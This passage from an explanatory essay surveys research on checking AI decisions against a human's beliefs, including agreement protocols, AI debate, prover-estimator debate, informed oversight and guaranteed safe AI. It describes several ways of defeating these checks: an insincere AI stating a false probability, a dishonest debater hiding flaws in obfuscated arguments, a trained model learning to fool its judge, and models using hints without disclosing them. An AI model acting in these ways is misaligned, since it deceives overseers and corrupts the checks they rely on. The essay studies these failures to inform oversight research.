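We can work out the limits from the table. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who already had good blood pressure. B succeeds for all of them, so its overall success rate must be between 40 per cent (if it fails for everyone else) and 100 per cent. A succeeds for half of them, so its rate must be between 20 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either treatment. If the success rates were the same but more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure, B's lowest possible rate would be above A's highest, and observers could be certain that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that no other method can do better from the record alone, because whenever the ranges overlap, A is better under one model that fits the record and B is better under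 another.

Under less favourable assumptions, an observer can predict less from the AI's past behaviour. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed, but nobody has specified how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI might be pursuing a goal with no known relation to the one people observe. If the two goals are closely related, the observer can still narrow down its choices somewhat. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no record of behaviour can show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, where a fair decision is one that would have had equally good results for the same person in a different group.

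Observing the AI under more varied conditions helps, especially conditions in which people have deliberately changed something. For the water filter that removes one substance from the groundwater but not the other, a trial on one small reservoir might reveal more than another decade of ordinary records.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

Another approach is to build an AI whose planning method comes with a guarantee. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes an AI with an explicit world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The AI uses the model to simulate its options several steps ahead, asks a sample of people to rate the predicted states, and takes the action with the best estimated total. The paper combines the utilities of a whole society into one welfare score, but for a single human the score is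 that person's utility.

They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any state, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its expected total welfare is within ε of the best possible. They prove that such a policy exists, and that a computer could run it, if the world model is accurate enough. For every state and action, the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's must be less than

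ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability function is from another. ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible total welfare, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before.

This condition is very demanding. If γ is 0.9 and we want to be within 5 per cent of the whole range, the limit is about 0.00000003. If the true chance of some event is 0.5, the model's estimate can then be off by only about 0.0001. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, the estimate can be off by only about 0.000001. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that people are unlikely to use such policies as a main tool for social decisions.

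They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, which can apply to any AI, including one whose workings nobody understands. A safe policy avoids, with high probability, any action expected to leave society so badly off that even the best later decisions could not raise welfare to a chosen minimum. Developers would use the world model to estimate the value of each action and block any action unless its estimated value exceeds the minimum by a sufficient margin. The less accurate the model, the larger the margin has to be, and with a poor enough model every action would be blocked.

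Both guarantees require a bound on the model's error. People can measure that error exactly only if they already know the true probabilities, though they could use a cautious estimate instead. Under Demski's standard, where "best" means best by the human's own expectations, the model would have to match P_H instead of the true probabilities. It could then satisfy the theorem's condition even where the human is wrong about water systems. But nobody has written down P_H either, and the people who rate the predicted states would still have to understand those states in full.

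### Why no method works for every AI

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that there can be no general test of alignment. They imagine a program, called a judge, that approves or rejects any output an AI might give to any input. An AI is aligned if the judge would approve all its outputs. Suppose someone has written a verifier that reads the code of any AI and always determines correctly whether it is aligned. Someone else could then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier classes this AI as aligned, the AI produces an output the judge rejects, and if the verifier classes it as misaligned, the AI produces only outputs the judge approves. The verifier is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

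This is a case of Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The tests by Brown and colleagues don't contradict the theorem, because they assume that the AI is rational and answers truthfully. But no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program always acts on the preferences it reports.

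The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program has a property. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AIs from parts that people have already verified, and combining them only in ways that preserve the verified property. They also want every AI to be guaranteed to halt, meaning that it finishes its calculation after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this because it passes each input through a fixed number of layers. Its inputs also have a fixed size, so in principle someone could check every possible input, but an AI that reads 1,000 sensors would have far too many to check.

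A less demanding method is to run the judge on each output as the AI produces it, and substitute a harmless approved output whenever the judge rejects it. The combined system is then certain to satisfy the judge, whatever AI it contains. This guarantee can fail if the AI runs in a loop, feeding its outputs back in as inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that such an agent may never halt, and that a judge of single outputs doesn't evaluate their combined effect. It proposes limiting the total number of steps. It also acknowledges that making alignment decidable doesn't make an AI aligned.

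Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting makes a system checkable only if the system is fixed. If an AI can rewrite itself, he argues, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only systems that no longer change what they compute can have lasting certificates. This seems too strong if it is meant to cover every design. If an AI can rewrite everything except a filter on its outputs, the filter will keep blocking whatever the judge rejects, however the rest of the AI changes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such restrictions sacrifice generality, but that may be acceptable for a water system.

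The filter is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty in practice. For the water plan, the judge would have to determine whether building is the best action by P_H and U_H, given e. That could still be easier than finding the plan, just as checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

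## How much a human and an AI must exchange to agree

If the human and the AI can talk, the human may not need to read the sensor record or follow the AI's reasoning. Each could state an estimate of the water plan's chance of working, or of its expected utility, and revise it after hearing the other's. They could repeat this until their estimates match.

### Aumann's theorem

Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence differs and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

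To prove this, suppose the AI and the human start from the same prior, and it is common knowledge that the AI's probability for the event is p and the human's is q. Let C be the set of all states of the world that their common knowledge leaves open. C divides into subsets, one for each body of evidence the AI might have. The AI's probability must be p in every subset, or p would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given C is an average of the AI's probabilities in these subsets, so it is also p. By the same reasoning about the human's evidence, it is q, so p and q are equal.

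The theorem assumes that each person updates correctly and knows how the other's probability depends on the other's evidence. It also requires common knowledge, which is a strong condition. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes two people who know that they disagree, which is possible because their disagreement isn't common knowledge. Announcing their probabilities once may not end the disagreement, because each announcement gives the other person a reason to revise.

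Suppose the human and the AI both start with a prior of 0.4 that the water plan will work, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI has the sensor record e, which is nine times as likely if the plan will work as if it will fail. The human has heard from the crew who laid the old pipes that the ground shifts, and this report is three times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will work. The two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the plan will work.

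1. The AI's odds are 6 to 1, so it announces 0.857. The human's own odds at this point are 2 to 9, a probability of 0.18.
2. The human knows that the AI started at 2 to 3, so its evidence must favour the plan by a factor of nine. They multiply their own odds by nine, get 2 to 1, and announce 0.667.
3. The AI expected 6 to 1 from a human with no evidence. It infers that the human's evidence counts against the plan by a factor of three, and also moves to 2 to 1.

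Both now give the plan a probability of 0.667 and an expected utility of about +3.3. The human still hasn't read any of the sensors, and the AI still doesn't know about the crew, because they have exchanged only the strength of their evidence. Averaging their first estimates would have given about 0.52, which barely favours building.

### How many messages it takes

Scott Aaronson suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest, rational people still disagree. As Aaronson reports in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), he found the opposite. Suppose two people with a common prior take turns announcing their expectation of some quantity between 0 and 1. They will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

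1 / (δε²)

messages. The amount of evidence they have doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for 20 sensors as for 20,000.

The reason is that better information spreads out a person's estimates, which raises the average of their squares over everything that might happen. For the water plan, someone with no evidence always estimates 0.4, so the average square is 0.16. Someone who will learn whether e turns up estimates either 0.857 or 0.069, and the average square is about 0.31. As long as the two people still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². It can't exceed 1, so disagreement this large has to end.

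To agree on an expected utility, they must first rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The utilities of the water plan run from −10 to +10, so agreement to within one point means an ε of 0.05. If δ is also 0.05, the limit is 8,000 messages. If the plan might poison the supply, an outcome with a utility of −1,000, one point is a much smaller part of the range, and the limit rises to about 20 million messages. These are worst cases, and the exchange above took only two messages. But the bound is much less reassuring when a disaster is possible, and the fraction δ of cases in which they fail to agree might include the disaster.

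The human and the AI need only say whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an outsider who had heard only the conversation would estimate. The number of messages still grows in the same way as ε and δ shrink, although the bound in Aaronson's proof, which he didn't try to optimise, is about 3,000 times as large.

### What an agreed estimate is worth

Aaronson measures only how long people take to agree, and says that whether their estimates match reality is irrelevant to this question. People can agree immediately without using what each of them knows. Suppose the new pipes will last only if the metal suits the soil. There are two possible metals and two possible soils, and each metal suits a different soil. The AI knows which soil the region has, and the human knows which metal the contractor bought. If all four combinations are equally likely, the AI and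 the human each give a probability of 0.5 that the pipes will last. They announce 0.5, learn nothing, and agree that building has an expected utility of 0. If they had pooled their evidence, they would have known whether to build, and their expected utility would have been +5.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that this cannot happen when each person's evidence adds less once you have the other's. Two people who nearly agree are then also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence. The soil and the metal don't meet this condition, because each is worthless without the other. An AI's measurements and a human's local knowledge might often fail it for the same reason.

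In the original water plan, the human has no evidence of their own, so they adopt the AI's 0.857 and the exchange ends. The human is deferring to the AI, which requires the same grounds as letting it decide. Even when both sides have evidence, Aaronson shows that each should expect the other's new estimate to match their own on average. If Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5 per cent chance and Alice tells him her estimate is 90 per cent, she should expect his new estimate to average 90 per cent. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib quotes, call someone's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, but it is a good summary only if you know how they arrived at it.

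In the earlier example, the AI honestly arrives at 0.64 from a prior of 0.6 and a weak sensor record. A human who thinks the AI started from 0.4 will also move to 0.64 and approve the plan. The two agree, but by the human's own probabilities the record supports only 0.44, so building is wrong.

If the human knows that the AI started from 0.6, they can work out the strength of the record, a factor of 1.2, apply it to their own prior and refuse. The AI stays at 0.64 and the human at 0.44, so they never agree, but the human now has the right answer by P_H. Knowing the AI's prior is therefore more useful than agreeing with its conclusion when checking a decision against the human's own beliefs.

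All of this assumes that the AI is sincere. An AI whose goal was to build regardless of what the sensors recorded could announce 0.857, and the human would have nothing to examine except that number.

### Many values, many people and different priors

People and AIs may have different priors, and they usually care about more than one quantity. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's framework to both cases. There are N agents, at least one of them human, and M objectives, such as safe water, low cost and little disruption. Each objective j has a function f_j that gives every possible state a score from 0 to 1. The agents agree when, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

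Pr( |E_i(f_j) − E_k(f_j)| ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j

where E_i(f_j) is the score that agent i expects, ε_j is the largest gap that counts as agreement, and δ_j limits the chance of a larger one. The agents could also agree directly on an action, if f_j represents which action is best.

D is the number of possible states. The prior distance, ν, measures how far apart two agents' priors are. When each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. If the human gives the water plan a 0.4 chance and the AI gives it 0.9, then ν is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If they share a prior, ν is 0.

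Nayebi's main bounds for ideal reasoners, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Conversation | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any method, in the worst case | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Beliefs may not end up further apart than they began | At least MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Each bit shifts beliefs only gradually, and the agents first establish a common prior in a standard way | At least MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
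| Nayebi's own method | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Here δ is the chance that agreement fails on any objective, and ε is the smallest of the tolerances.

For one human, one AI and one objective, the first bound is tiny. With 1,000 objectives and ten agents, it is 25,000 times larger. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This is a stronger claim than the bound supports, because the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M. The amount of communication required becomes prohibitive if there are exponentially many separate values, for example one for each state of the world, and if they are as unrelated as in the worst case. The bound also counts all bits equally, though an AI might easily get many of them from what people have already written.

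The number of states is a more serious problem. With the 20 high-or-low sensors from earlier, D is about a million, and the third bound is about four million bits when ν is 1. With 1,000 sensors, no conversation could be long enough. But this bound applies only to agents who follow the procedure in that row.

Nayebi's own method has two stages. First, the agents announce their expectations, and each surprising announcement rules out some states, until a single prior could account for everyone's current beliefs. Then they run Aaronson's procedure starting from that prior. The first stage contributes the term MN²D, and the second contributes the rest.

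The proof relies on the claim that, while agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message. That claim seems to need a further assumption. Suppose the human's prior is 0.4 and the AI's is 0.9, each knows the other's prior, and neither has any evidence. Neither is surprised by what the other announces, so ordinary updating will leave them at 0.4 and 0.9 however long they talk. They can agree only if they find new evidence or one of them gives up their prior, and under Demski's standard the human shouldn't be the one to give it up.

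### Limited reasoners and rare states

Real agents can't calculate exact expectations over a million states. Nayebi assumes only that they can score any given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. They estimate what the others would say by simulating them, and simulating them simulating others, so the work multiplies at every level. The time needed is of the order of

M × T × exp(N²D)

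ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. T is the time all the agents together need to draw and score one sample, with humans usually slower than AIs.

Sharing a prior removes the dependence on D, but the upper limit on the number of steps can still be enormous. Nayebi considers two agents with a common prior and one objective, who only have to come within 0.5 of each other half the time. If they also have to be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners, the limit is a number with about 19 trillion digits. It applies to one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long.

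Adding noise to the messages can help. An agent whose estimate is close to the line between "medium" and "high" may send the wrong word because of a tiny sampling error. Aaronson has the agents deliberately add random noise, which blurs the line and hides such errors. The probability of the noise has to tail off gradually. Nayebi found that uniform noise, which is equally likely anywhere in its range and impossible outside it, isn't sufficient.

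Sampling can miss rare states however carefully the agents exchange messages. If two priors differ only about a valve setting that poisons the supply one time in a million, the agents will need about a million samples to find it. Nayebi proves that every sampling method of this kind has such cases, and that the number of samples can grow exponentially with D. He concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on an objective while defeating its purpose, is "globally inevitable". The proposition shows that sampling overlooks rare states. It does not show that a particular AI will exploit them, though training an AI to score highly may well lead it to do so.

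In slides for a June 2026 talk, which keep the same bounds, Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer things. These could be a small set of values suited to a particular use, such as writing code, or a few values that almost everyone accepts, such as corrigibility. He also recommends concentrating on the states where safety is at stake and testing those through repeated interaction, instead of covering every state evenly.

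For the water plan, the human and the AI might agree only on the chances that the system works, fails harmlessly or poisons someone. That reduces a million states to three, but the human would rely on the AI to sort the million sensor records into those three outcomes. Corrigibility is also easier to agree on than the best water system, but agreeing on it doesn't settle whether the human should approve this plan.

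### Replacing the common prior with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does not assume that the two parties share a prior or reason perfectly. In its example, each day a doctor and a predictive model exchange predictions about one patient until they agree, and then both see the patient's outcome. The model was trained on data from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

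The two need what the paper calls conversation calibration rather than a shared prior. On the days when the model said 80 per cent and the doctor replied 60, for example, the outcome should have occurred 60 per cent of the time. For every other pair of consecutive statements, too, the outcome should occur at the rate given in the second. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but much simpler reasoners can meet it too. The paper gives an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets it, whoever the model is talking to.

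If both sides are calibrated and there are enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's bound. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are more accurate on average than either side's first predictions, which doesn't follow from Aumann's theorem.

The human and the AI can also exchange just their recommended actions. The human has a utility function, scaled from 0 to 1, and each side names the action it expects to be best by that function. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 400 when both are 0.05, compared with 8,000 for numerical predictions.

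Suppose the AI says "build" and the human, after hearing this, still expects refusing to be better by more than ε. If the human is calibrated, refusing is better by more than ε on average on the days when this happens. Each disagreement raises the average utility of the latest recommendation, and since utility can't exceed 1, they can't disagree for many rounds. The number of possible outcomes doesn't affect the limit on rounds, but it does affect how many days the human and the AI need.

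Calibration is easier to check than a common prior, because anyone can count how often predictions come true without following either side's reasoning. This check would expose the AI that starts from 0.6 when 0.4 is closer to the truth, since plans it rated at 0.64 would work less than 64% of the time. If the human's prior were wrong instead, the human's predictions would fail the same check, and the human would have their own reason to revise that prior.

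But the counting requires many similar decisions whose results soon become known. A hospital makes many such decisions, but a region might rebuild its water system only once in a generation. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a rare disaster could fall on one of the days it leaves out. Collina and colleagues also assume that both sides act in good faith, and an AI's perfect record on small repairs can't guarantee that it will do so when the whole system is rebuilt.

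## Checking a decision through arguments and formal proofs

A human can sometimes check an AI's answer without assuming that the AI is sincere, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, regardless of who supplied the numbers or why.

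If the AI claims that its route for the main pipe costs less than the budget, the human can check by adding up the bills. The human can't confirm that no cheaper route exists this way, but a second AI could refute that claim by producing a cheaper route, and the human would only have to compare two totals.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a general method. Two AIs receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

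Suppose the water plan's sensor record contains a million pressure readings, and the human wants to know whether fewer than 50,000 are outside the safe range. The adviser, the AI that proposed the plan, claims there are 40,000. There are actually 60,000, and the opponent, a second AI, has counted them.

1. The adviser has to state how many unsafe readings are in each half of the record. It claims 15,000 in the first half and 25,000 in the second, which add up to 40,000.
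2. The true figures are 15,000 and 45,000, so the opponent challenges the second half.
3. The adviser has to divide its 25,000 between the two halves of that half. At least one of the new figures must be false, and the opponent challenges it.
4. After at most 20 rounds, a single reading remains. The adviser claims it is safe, the human looks at it, and it isn't.

The human has checked about 20 additions and one reading. If the adviser had told the truth, the opponent would have had no false figure to challenge and would have lost. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a very large number. They point out that debate works only if the AIs can't lie about what they reveal at the end. The human must therefore be able to look up any reading directly.

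To decide whether to build, the human needs to know whether the record is more than 1.5 times as likely, by their own probabilities, if the plan will work as it is if the plan will fail. Counting unsafe readings doesn't settle this. The AIs could split this question too. If the readings are independent given whether the plan will work, the ratio for the whole record is the product of the ratios for each reading. The debate would end with the human judging one reading. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments like this one as defining what is correct, which makes debate a natural way to work out what P_H implies.

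The last judgment may require more precision than anyone can manage. If a thousand equally strong readings together favour the plan by a factor of nine, each one favours it by a factor of only 1.0022. A human who judged every reading 0.2 per cent too low would calculate a combined factor of about 1.2 and refuse the plan.

Developers would mainly use debate for training. Once an AI had learned that honest answers win debates, it could answer questions without one. For a decision as large as the water plan, the human might still insist on a debate.

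### What the theory assumes of the judge

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If one AI supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can also deal with problems in the class NP, which includes finding factors. With debate, the judge can go further. Let H be the judge's verdict on question q after the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The adviser can win if

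there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in the class PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation took exponentially long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

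The judge in these theorems is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it never makes a mistake. By contrast, a human who gets one addition in a hundred wrong has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 additions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies conversations between one AI and a fallible human, and states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying these guarantees has to measure or bound both rates for each use.

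Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and list several ways in which real debates could fail. If the adviser opens with a falsehood the human already believes, the human may reject any argument against it. Debates could also fail when they involve chance events. Suppose the AIs debate a simulation of how the ground will move over 50 years, with some randomness at every step. A dishonest adviser could choose movements that are each plausible but almost never occur together. The simulation as a whole would be misleading, but the opponent would find no false step to challenge.

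### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power. If their power is limited, a dishonest adviser can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. An adviser claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The adviser divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so the opponent can't tell which range to challenge. If an argument has ten parts at each of six levels and a single flaw at the bottom, an opponent who picks at random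 will find the flaw one time in a million.

Such arguments came up unplanned in Barnes's work on debate before 2020, so the worry isn't only theoretical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest side with limited computing power can win. But under these rules the AIs must write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the advantage of narrowing a dispute to one small claim.

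Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but changes the opponent's job:

1. The adviser, or prover, splits its claim into parts.
2. The opponent, or estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts but doesn't have to find a false one.
3. The prover chooses a part whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process for that part.
4. At the bottom level, a human judges the part that remains.

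At each level, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward depends on the size of the error. Suppose that exactly one of ten parts is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 0.9 chance of being true while recognizing that they can't all be true. The prover will usually choose a true part, and the estimator's error will then be only 0.1. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error will be 0.01, so the prover earns almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

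Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every question its argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose the adviser argues that the ground is firm because 66 of 99 soil surveys support this. At least 17 of the 66, or about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 surveys supported the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50.

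An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose, so the method rejects some good plans. A dishonest prover gains nothing from instability, because an estimator with more computing power can still beat it on average. The extra computation is large, though, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

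The guarantee for training is also demanding. If ρ is 4 and the debate has five levels, guaranteeing that 95 per cent of answers are correct requires each of the two conditions to hold on all but about two questions in a million. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

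The guarantee covers only averages, so the one question the method gets wrong could be the water plan. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation for the same class of problems. The adviser states whether each part of its argument is true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the adviser loses, or picks a part at random according to a fixed rule. If the adviser falsely claims that two-thirds of the surveys support its argument, at least a quarter of those surveys don't, so a random choice exposes the lie with a probability of at least 1/4. Over five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 debates are enough to catch the lie 95 per cent of the time. Checking every part at every level, with 99 parts each time, would involve more than nine billion claims.

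Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it only asks people for verdicts and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

Conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence tend to be stable. The claim that all 3,000 valve settings are safe is very unstable, because one bad setting makes it false. Engineers could make it more stable by changing the plan, for example by adding enough backup valves that no single failure matters.

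### How debate has worked in experiments

The only results in the 2018 paper came from a game with handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a weak classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Later experiments with text had mixed results, but two recent studies found that debate helps human judges. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100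 words.

| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

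We can compare these figures with the water plan's threshold if we assume that the judges were equally accurate about true and false claims. After a debate about COVID-19, the judges would accept a true claim about 2.3 times as often as a false one, which is above the 1.5 the human needs. The ratio for Carro and colleagues' single judges is only about 1.4, but the weighted vote raises it to about 1.9. Part of the single judges' improvement may just be a loss of confidence in false beliefs, since tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 50 per cent.

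AI judges benefited less consistently. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with each solution. Debate raised a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Letting the two sides reply to each other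 had no measurable benefit, so the gains came from having a second opinion and not from the step-by-step narrowing that the theory describes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to fool it. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's ratings kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to manipulate the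 judge unless developers restrict them.

### An overseer that knows what the AI knows

Debate fails if the opponent doesn't know enough to catch the adviser. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, has also studied how an overseer could know everything the AI it oversees knows, a problem he calls informed oversight. As a step towards this, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each AI in a debate read the other's internal activity. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

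Christiano calls the property that the overseer needs universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to an AI if its beliefs are at least as good as any beliefs we could reasonably attribute to the AI. Let E_O(X) be the overseer's expectation of some quantity X. For every X, the human should then have

E_H(X | E_O(X), E_A(X)) = E_O(X)

A human who had heard the overseer's estimate would gain nothing from also hearing the AI's. If any part of the water AI's calculations indicated that a filter leaves a poison in the water, a universal overseer's estimate of the danger would take this into account, even if the AI did not report it.

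Nobody has proved that an overseer for a real AI achieves universality. The definition depends on which beliefs we could reasonably attribute to an AI, and there is no agreed way to identify a neural network's beliefs. The best-known approach to building such an overseer is amplification, in which a human splits a question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer those, sometimes by splitting them further, and the human combines the answers. Amplification would achieve universality only if people could reach, by steps they can follow, everything an AI might learn by trial and error in training. ARC's work on the diamond in the vault couldn't rule out that an AI would learn some things more efficiently than any such process. Reading the AI's written reasoning is not enough either, since researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often used a planted hint without mentioning it in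 their reasoning.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a formal proof requires neither an opponent nor an overseer. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a fairly simple program can check the whole proof. Mathematicians often use Lean, a programming language that can check proofs this way. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, which had also translated each argument into Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing step.

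The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released that October are a more mixed collection, and only some have Lean versions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, and that three manuscripts were withdrawn because of a sign error in a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that results without Lean versions might contain errors. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains, this wasn't an endorsement of the proofs.

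People can accept the results that Lean has checked without trusting the model or understanding how it found the proofs. Someone still has to read the theorem, because Lean establishes only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and premises as written. For a famous open problem, that reader can compare the theorem with a published statement, but the human with the water plan has no such statement of P_H and U_H.

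### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and others would like to have similar guarantees for AIs that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components:

| Component | Purpose | Example for the water plan |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings | The pressures and ground movements that are possible under each valve setting |
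| Safety specification | States the property that the AI must satisfy | No pipe exceeds its rated pressure, and the water passes the standard test |
| Verifier | Establishes that the AI satisfies the specification, according to the world model | Checks a proof that covers every situation the model allows |

The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it can bound the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible. It holds even if the AI is insincere and nobody can follow how it found its valve settings, as long as the AI can't tamper with the three components.

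However, the guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification. In the earlier groundwater example, substance x makes people ill but the standard test reacts only to y. A verifier could correctly prove that filtered water will pass the test, and people would still fall ill. Checking the proof would not reveal that the specification left out illness, which is what U_H is about.

Errors in the world model are just as serious. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, the plan has at most a 0.0001 chance of poisoning the supply. The human gives a probability of 0.02 to the model having left out something important, and thinks that in that case the chance of poisoning would be 0.1. By P_H, the chance is then up to

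0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021

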